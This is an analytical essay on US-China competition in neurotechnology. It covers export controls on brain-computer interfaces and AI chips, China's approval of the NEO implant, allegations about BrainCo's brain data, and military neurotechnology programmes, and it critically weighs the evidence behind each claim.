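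The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) justifies the listing by citing a "body of information" that the academy and its institutes used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". BIS did not publish that information, describe a weapon or name the institute that was working on one. "Brain-control weaponry" could mean weapons that control people's brains or weapons that soldiers control with their own brains, such as a drone flown through a BCI.

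The export rules require BIS to have "specific and articulable facts" before it lists an organisation, so officials presumably had some evidence, but outsiders cannot judge how good it was. Kendler repeated the sentence to Congress in July 2023 without adding much. The Washington Times (2023) reports that she linked the measures to intelligence that the Chinese military was working on "novel biological weapons that evade detection, attribution and treatment". That sounds more like work on pathogens and toxins than on electronic devices.

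On WBUR, Farahany said that the Biden administration had "sanctioned" several Chinese companies over "purported brain control weapons". She told the Carnegie Council that the United States had "issued sanctions" over China's reported development of "brain-controlled weapons". Like the government, she hedged both times about the weapons. But the academy is a military research organisation, not a group of companies, and lawyers generally distinguish an Entity List designation from sanctions, which can freeze a target's assets or forbid people to do business with it. The listing restricts what people may supply to the academy but does not by itself stop them from buying from it.

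The Commerce Department's listings are often mistaken for sanctions, partly because the Treasury Department announced actual sanctions on other Chinese companies the same day, barring Americans from trading shares in companies such as the drone maker DJI. Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* distinguishes the two actions, but a law firm's alert, *Treasury, Commerce Target Dozens of Chinese Companies Over Surveillance, National Security Concerns*, conflates them, and The Washington Times calls the Commerce listings sanctions throughout.

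The wording hardly matters for a radio audience. More importantly, Farahany mentioned the listing to the Carnegie Council while describing China's investments in cognitive warfare. The listing shows that American officials believed the academy was doing this work but, without their evidence, does not show whether they were right.

It has had at least one practical effect on brain technology. BIS fined Plexon, a small neuroscience company in Dallas, $1.7 million for sending the academy systems that record from electrodes in animals' brains, according to Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine*. BIS suspended the penalty provided that Plexon completed an audit and committed no further violations. The equipment was not on the control list as a BCI. BIS reportedly classified it under a computer heading, in a range of codes used for lesser concerns such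 as anti-terrorism. A civilian hospital in Shanghai could probably have bought the same recorder without a licence.

### Whether chip controls backfired

Farahany has not said whether she wants export controls on BCIs. On WBUR she described the Commerce Department's conference and the anxiety about an arms race that led to it, without taking a side. Her clearest statement about export controls concerns AI chips.

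In *Why China Quit US Chips*, a published lecture for her Duke course on AI law, Farahany (2025) argues that US export controls on AI chips "may well backfire, depending on their objective". Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that it said had cost $6 million to build, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. She concludes that DeepSeek exists "because of our restrictions, not despite them". In her account, the controls had cut it off from Nvidia's best chips, from weaker alternatives and from the Dutch machines that China would need to make its own, so it had to use less computing power. It divided each layer of its model into 256 specialised "experts" and used only eight of them for each small piece of text.

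Some of this is wrong. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to its technical report. Nvidia had designed these chips to fall just under the limits that BIS set in 2022, and could sell them to China until BIS tightened the rules a year later. The $6 million covered only the final training run, not the research before it. Farahany also mentions that GPT-4 reportedly uses the same mixture-of-experts design, and OpenAI faced no export ban. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek try harder to save computing power, but it cannot fully explain why DeepSeek used a technique that American companies were using too.

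The most useful part of her argument is her qualification about objectives, which her subtitle leaves out. The controls have failed if the aim was to stop China from building good AI, because the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. They look more successful if the aim was to limit China's computing power. Kendler told Congress in 2023 that the controls had restricted China's ability to make advanced chips itself, although it was still looking for ways to obtain them, The Washington Times reported. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, makes far fewer AI chips, and its best ones are less efficient. Kendler was defending her own department's policy, and this evidence doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused. Still, we would expect a country to have a shortage of chips if it could not buy the best machines for making them.

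Farahany's claim that the controls encouraged China to find substitutes is better supported. She published her lecture just after Beijing told its leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, and she wondered whether China was relying on efficient software or building its own hardware. It seems to have done some of both. DeepSeek, for example, has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. This does not show that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia, because training a model is a different task from running a finished one.

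The best-known advocates on each side have money at stake. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred on his Chinese competitors. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, defended the controls in January 2025. He argued that cheaper training makes chips more valuable, because companies spend the savings on building better models. This is a problem for Farahany, since a method that helps a company with few chips do more also helps a company with many. She partly concedes the point when she writes that American companies are copying the method while spending enormous sums on data centres.

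Nobody has yet tested a chip export control that is both consistent and watertight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* lists a restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip among the agency's 2025 achievements. In January 2026, however, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export certain advanced chips to China and began judging applications case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

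The US tightened its controls again in November. Chinese companies could get around the hardware controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power. It also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because the bureau fears that buyers will divert chips from them.

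The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Farahany would presumably disagree, since she counts TikTok's recommendation algorithm as part of cognitive warfare.

### What carries over to BCIs

The chip controls had a chance of working because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Farahany says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. BCIs have no obvious equivalent to these suppliers. BIS heard in 2018 that other countries already had the technology, and NSCEB notes that China has since approved an implant for commercial use ahead of the United States. A control could still hurt China if Americans made some component much better than anyone else, but BIS has not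 publicly identified such a component.

Software would be harder to control than hardware. Published research is outside the export rules, and scientists often publish their methods for decoding brain signals. Farahany writes that open source makes control of AI impossible. Her claim is too strong for large AI models, which still need many chips to run for millions of users, but it could be nearly true of a decoder that runs on an ordinary computer.

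Farahany is more concerned about the brain data that Chinese-made headbands collect from American users. An export control on implants would not address this, because the headbands are imported and only the data leaves the country. Lucille Tournas of the Institute of Neuroethics told the 2023 conference that data was not "an easy fit" with the commodities, software and technology that BIS controls. A 2022 bill would have created export controls on Americans' personal data, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

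Export controls on BCIs could also affect patients. BIS publishes a list of medical devices that have no entry on the Commerce Control List, and companies can send such devices to most countries without a licence. To control some BCIs, BIS would have to separate military equipment from medical equipment that may work in exactly the same way. It might follow the approach of its recent rule on laboratory instruments, which, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*, covers particular high-performance cell sorters and mass spectrometers rather than laboratory equipment in general. For example, it might control BCIs with more than a certain number of electrodes. But the implant with the most electrodes might also be the best one for a patient who cannot speak, and a company could design a product just under the limit, as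 Nvidia did with its H800 chip.

The Treasury Department has avoided this problem by using a very broad definition. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October, would bar Americans from most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop or produce BCIs. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) explains that the ban would cover implants, EEG headsets and the software for both, with no technical threshold or requirement for a military use. The same proposal restricts investment in quantum sensing only where the technology is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Ordinary supply contracts would generally fall outside the ban, so an American fund could not buy a private stake in a Chinese headset maker, but an American company could still sell it electrodes.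 The proposal is open for public comment until 7 December.

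## Competition between the United States and China in neurotechnology

Farahany thinks China's implants, consumer gadgets and military research all serve one national effort, and the case for banning investment in Chinese headset makers is strongest if she is right. In September 2025 she told reporters that nobody should look at a technology in isolation, and that China's investment in BCIs, together with its work on cognitive warfare and humanoid robots, was "a huge play". She opened a newsletter post, *BrainCo and China?*, with the quotation the same day. She had already said on WBUR that China was spending "tremendous dollars" on BCIs while working out how to disable brains or spy on them. She also worries about the data collected by Chinese-made headbands, including Entertech's Flowtime, a meditation device.

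China could be ahead of the United States in some areas of neurotechnology and behind in others. An implant that helps a paralysed man pick up a cup is of little use to a government that wants to know what its students feel, and a large collection of brain recordings from headbands will not help a surgeon. Comparisons of the two countries therefore need separate evidence for research, medical approval, manufacturing, data and military use.

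### Research and a forecast

Chinese neurotechnology research is strong. In *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024) looked for Chinese work on brain-computer interfaces with uses beyond treating illness. The team, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and King's College London, searched scholarly databases for "brain-computer interface" in English and Chinese and found 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022 with Chinese affiliations. Two specialists independently judged whether each paper showed a current or potential use in enhancing cognition beyond restoring lost function, and agreed that 106 did. The team added 35 papers from other sources, traced co-authors and references in several rounds, and ended with 663 papers and 114 patents.

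This method is a good way to find out who works on the subject but a poor way to measure how much a country does, because following co-authors mostly leads to more people in the same circles, and a better electrode for patients could easily count as having a "potential" use in enhancement. The team used only Chinese sources, so its conclusion that the work was comparable in sophistication to American and British research rests on expert judgement, not on the counts. That conclusion also doesn't put China ahead. For Farahany's argument, the most relevant finding is probably that Chinese scientists put particular effort into detecting cognitive and emotional states. The team deliberately left out military applications, although 24 of the papers had first authors at China's National University of Defense Technology.

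Kosal and Putney (2022), in *Neurotechnology and international security*, tried to predict which country would adopt BCIs first by sorting indicators according to the country each one favoured. (Margaret Kosal was the other guest on Farahany's WBUR programme.) The United States had a better system for basic research, a larger share of the market, and plans to spend $6 billion on its national brain project, compared with about $1 billion for China's. China had a government that could order people to use a technology, a brain project whose goals matched those of its army, and a public more willing to accept data collection. It also had nearly 300,000 research monkeys in breeding colonies, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Developers generally test implants on monkeys before people.

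To decide between the two sets of indicators, Kosal and Putney looked at who was already using BCIs. They found press reports that state-owned Chinese power and rail companies monitored workers with EEG headsets, and no similar reports about American companies. They concluded that China would be the first to adopt BCIs widely, in both commercial and military settings.

The forecast relies heavily on a few press reports. All of the examples are civilian, so the military half of the forecast depends on an assumption that armies will adopt BCIs after civilians do. A single comparison of two countries cannot show which indicators matter, so if China does go first, it will still be unclear whether the reason was its research on monkeys, its culture or its government's power to give orders. The scores for culture come partly from surveys of IBM employees, and earlier researchers had used them to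 study the adoption of technologies such as mobile phones. Kosal and Putney concede that information on Chinese spending was scarce and that better information might change their conclusion.

### The first approved implant

On 13 March 2026, China's drug regulator approved NEO, a medical implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, Reuters reported that day. China was the first country to approve an implanted brain-computer interface of this kind for commercial sale.

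The approval came in March, although some outlets date it to June. Fudan University, whose Huashan Hospital helped to lead the trial, announced it on 17 March in *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). The Next Web's *China just approved the world's first commercial brain implant* (2026) appeared on 8 June. Semafor's *A Sputnik moment*, which treats a March funding round as past news, places the approval "earlier this week".

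*World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* (Gong, 2026) reports that China's approval of the device covers only patients aged 18 to 60 who have quadriplegia from a spinal injury in the neck and cannot grasp things. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* adds that patients must still have some upper-arm function. The implant is about the size of a coin and sits on the brain's outer membrane. When the patient imagines moving a hand, the implant picks up the brain signals and sends them to a robotic glove.

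Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, instead threads electrodes into the brain. Kosal and Putney explain that electrodes that penetrate the brain can record single cells, but scarring degrades the signal over time. Electrodes on the surface may stay stable for longer but pick up only the combined activity of many cells. The device China approved is therefore less invasive but probably captures less detail. In *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*, Paradromics objects to headlines about China pulling ahead and calls the situation "more nuanced". Paradromics makes a competing implant and has an interest in saying this, but it is right on this point.

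Fudan reports that the trial had 32 patients. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026) reports that a year after surgery 81.3 per cent of participants had significantly better use of their arms and hands even without the glove. Yicai gives no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the implant rather than from a year of practice. The first commercial patient, a man named Xu, had his operation in July and can now pick up objects and pour water with the system. He would like it to be lighter and to allow finer finger movements.

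By 5 December, surgeons in China had completed 14 commercial implantations, and about 120 people there had lived with some kind of BCI implant for more than a month. In the United States, no implanted BCI has market approval. Neuralink has had more than 30 trial participants, and in November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin what the company calls the first pivotal trial of such an implant in the country. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that success in the trial would not automatically let Neuralink sell the device. China is clearly ahead in approval, but 14 patients is far short of the widespread adoption that Kosal and Putney predicted.

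### Factories, money and brain data

Beijing wants its BCI industry to grow quickly. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives priority to BCIs, which a July 2025 government strategy had already named a "future industry" alongside quantum technology and 6G. The state is also preparing hospitals to use them. ICRC's *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025) notes that China's health insurance authority created fee categories for implanting and removing the devices in March 2025. More than 30 hospitals now run BCI units, according to MERICS's *China's swift moves on brain-computer interfaces challenge Europe and the US*. The Wire China's *China Applies its Industrial Playbook to Brain Chips* (2026) attributes a wave of new start-ups to government-led support.

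Private money has followed. Yicai counts 99 investment deals by mid-September, worth 9.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion), nearly four times the total for all of 2025. More than 150 exhibitors showed chips, implants and surgical robots at a recent industry conference, which is evidence of a supply chain but not of how many reliable implants anyone can make. Blackrock Neurotech's chief executive has complained that losing Chinese chip factories would ruin his industry. His complaint is arguably better evidence of China's manufacturing strength, since he had no reason to flatter a competitor.

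Staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, brought these developments together in a September 2026 paper that does not necessarily represent the commission's official position. They describe China as "emerging as the new global leader" and criticize the United States for having no comparable national strategy. Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026) presented the analysis as a sign of wider friction over the life sciences.

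The staff write that BCIs could train "the next-generation" of AI models with brain data, and that treating such data as a strategic resource could bring enormous advantages. These models could mean software that turns brain signals into hand movements or words, or general AI systems such as chatbots. The first kind does improve with more recordings to train on, and the staff reasonably complain that today's implants learn from small datasets. It is much less clear that brain recordings would improve a general AI system, and the staff cite no experiment in which they did. They also do not estimate how much data either country holds, so the paper does not show which country is ahead.

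The type of data matters too. A few hundred hours of recordings from electrodes in the speech areas of one patient's brain may be more useful to an implant maker than headband recordings from thousands of people. The headband data could still help someone track attention or mood across a population, which is closer to what worries Farahany.

### BrainCo

BrainCo is the most detailed test case for that worry. Bicheng Han, a Chinese student at Harvard, founded the company in 2015, and it is now based in Hangzhou. It sells an EEG headband called FocusCalm, which it says helps people train their concentration. In September 2025, Hunterbrook Media, the outlet that quoted Farahany, published an investigation of the company by Nardi, Patel and colleagues, *The "Harvard" Startup That Became A "Little Dragon" in China*.

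There is good evidence that the Chinese state has a stake in BrainCo. The company announced a $15 million round in 2017 whose investors included China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned conglomerate. Later, a fund belonging to Zhejiang province announced that it had invested 200 million yuan, about $27 million. Hunterbrook calls the conglomerate a sanctioned military contractor, which is true today, but the US Treasury did not bar Americans from buying its securities until 2021. The investments do not show that the state directed BrainCo's research or received its users' data.

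The evidence on BrainCo's data is more mixed. In a 2019 interview, Han said the company had EEG recordings from more than 50,000 people, including over 6,000 students in Latin America. Riccardo Ceccarelli, an Italian sports doctor who trains athletes with the headband, said every session goes to the cloud. He said the tennis player Jannik Sinner and the skier Mikaela Shiffrin had used it. BrainCo has also advertised links with American Olympic weightlifting and bobsleigh teams. One of the company's privacy policies lists raw EEG among the data it collects.

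BrainCo told Hunterbrook that recordings stay on the user's device and that the application deletes them after each use. In its policy for FocusCalm, revised three days after that reply, the company says that only computed scores reach its servers and that nobody can turn the scores back into brain signals. In its older general policy, BrainCo promises to store data from American devices in the United States but reserves the right to share aggregated information with its offices abroad.

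These statements are hard to reconcile, and BrainCo's denial is harder to believe because its founder boasted of the opposite. But Han is an unreliable source for either side. In the same 2019 interview he claimed access to a huge Harvard database of brain recordings, and Harvard said it didn't know what he meant. Two other pieces of Hunterbrook's evidence are weaker than they look. A patent application describing a headband that sends data to cloud servers shows what the company designed, but not necessarily what it sells. The instructions for software developers on receiving brain data "every half second" could describe a program running on the wearer's own phone.

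Hunterbrook infers that BrainCo "likely harvested" data from athletes and schoolchildren, and that Chinese authorities could demand any data that reached the company's offices in China. Chinese law makes the second inference reasonable. However, the investigation documents no transfer of an American athlete's recordings to the Chinese government or army.

A former BrainCo executive doubted that there was much worth taking and called the idea of getting meaningful brain waves from the headband "pseudoscience-y". Farahany disagreed. She told Hunterbrook that AI can now find signals in what people used to discard as noise, and that companies can reprocess old recordings if they kept them in raw form. Deletion is therefore very important, because any raw recordings BrainCo has kept may become more revealing every year. Better AI will recover very little if the company has kept only a score for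 each session.

BrainCo also illustrates Farahany's three-part "huge play." It makes artificial hands for amputees and sells a version for humanoid robots, including those made by Unitree, a Chinese company that members of Congress have linked to China's army. The artificial hands read electrical signals from muscles in the remaining arm, while BrainCo's headbands read brain activity. A company can profit from both without feeding athletes' brain recordings to robots, and Hunterbrook found no evidence that BrainCo had done so. BrainCo denies any military collaboration but would not answer specific questions about its partners.

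Two days after the article appeared, three Republican committee and subcommittee chairmen wrote to the attorney general asking for an investigation. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) letter cites Hunterbrook for its main allegations, along with BrainCo's privacy policy, and contains no independent findings. Hunterbrook quotes three Democratic senators who had warned that Chinese companies were developing "purported brain-control weaponry". That phrase comes from BIS's 2021 listing, which concerned a military academy, not companies.

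Hunterbrook has an unusual financial interest in its reporting because its affiliate, Hunterbrook Capital, may trade on it before publication. When the BrainCo article was published, the outlet said that the fund held no related positions but that this could change. BrainCo was preparing to go public at a reported valuation of $1.3 billion. The disclosure is a reason to check the article's inferences against its documents. The documents on funding are more reliable than the claims about harvesting.

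### The American military

Farahany told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that every military in the world has invested in neurotechnology, including drugs to enhance soldiers. She does not present it as a Chinese invention. Her claim about every military is surely too strong, and she acknowledged that little information is public about the use of neurotechnology for surveillance, but the American programmes are old and large.

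Her book discusses work by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. NSCEB credits DARPA and the National Institutes of Health with driving American BCI research for two decades. Kosal and Putney put military spending on neuroscience in the hundreds of millions of dollars. One DARPA programme, Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, paid teams to develop devices that could read from and write to the brains of healthy service members without surgery. Possible methods included sound, light and magnetic fields. If a Chinese military agency announced the same programme, both Farahany's critics and her supporters would probably treat it as evidence of cognitive warfare.

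The Air Force has a smaller project, worth $1.2 million, with Neurable, an American company that builds EEG sensors into headphones. These headphones resemble the earbuds that Farahany worries about. A sensor that warns a pilot about fatigue could prevent a crash, but if commanders keep the recordings, they might also use them to decide whom to promote or discharge.

Hunterbrook reports that China's People's Liberation Army has hosted national BCI competitions, and that its medical research arm has worked with companies on training soldiers' memory and attention. The ICRC describes a Chinese national strategy that combines civilian research with military applications. China's closer links between companies and the army could help it adopt a useful device faster than the United States. The NSCEB gives the example of soldiers steering swarms of drones "at the speed of thought", but it describes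 this as something countries could do and cites a 2019 magazine article. The evidence for both countries shows intent and experiments, but neither has publicly shown a BCI that gives its troops an advantage in combat.

### What a race would be for

Farahany described to Hunterbrook a scenario in which a state shows its citizens propaganda and secretly records their brain responses to look for anger or dissent. She called this perhaps the most powerful oppression possible without physical harm. There are signs of interest in such monitoring in China. In a 2022 video, a government-run institute claimed that it could measure Communist Party members' loyalty with EEG and facial recognition. It deleted the video after an outcry, and the claim is not evidence that the technology worked. BrainCo also won a contract to supply headbands for schoolchildren with special needs in Ningxia, a region where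 the state closely controls its Muslim minority, though the contract does not show that officials meant to test anyone's loyalty.

The government in Farahany's scenario need not be Chinese. American companies already advertise headsets for monitoring workers, and an American agency could demand recordings from an American firm. Her warning about China and her warning about governments in general both support limits on what any company may collect and keep. They conflict over proposals for the United States to catch up, because catching up means building more of the databases and devices that she thinks a government could abuse.

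In the commission's paper, for example, staff note that China has no privacy or security rules specific to neural data "to slow them down". To a defender of cognitive liberty, such rules exist largely to slow the collection of brain data.

People who describe a race often use it to argue for policy changes. NSCEB asks for a national coordinating office, more research money, faster clinical trials, simpler FDA approval and a quicker route to Medicare coverage. The experts it consulted included company representatives and venture capitalists. Max Hodak, who runs the neurotechnology company Science Corp., told a Semafor conference that in ten years wealthy Americans might have to go to Shanghai for the best cancer care without major regulatory reform. MERICS, a German think tank on China, uses NEO's approval to criticise Europe's "ethics-heavy" approach.

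Such interests can affect which numbers people choose. To show how slow American regulation is, NSCEB states that new neurological treatments entering the first phase of trials have a 5.9 per cent chance of approval and take 11.1 years on average. Its source covers drug development, which follows a different process from implants. NSCEB's other complaints are stronger. Funding for the main American brain research programme has fallen by about half in three years, and Medicare does not yet pay for implanted BCIs. Fixing both problems would help paralysed patients regardless of what China does.

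The best argument for racing anyway comes from Kosal and Putney, who think the first country to adopt BCIs widely may set the ethical norms for everybody else. This would favour an American lead if American rules protected people better. But NSCEB proposes a shared national source of biological data, including neural data, without proposing any privacy rules for it.
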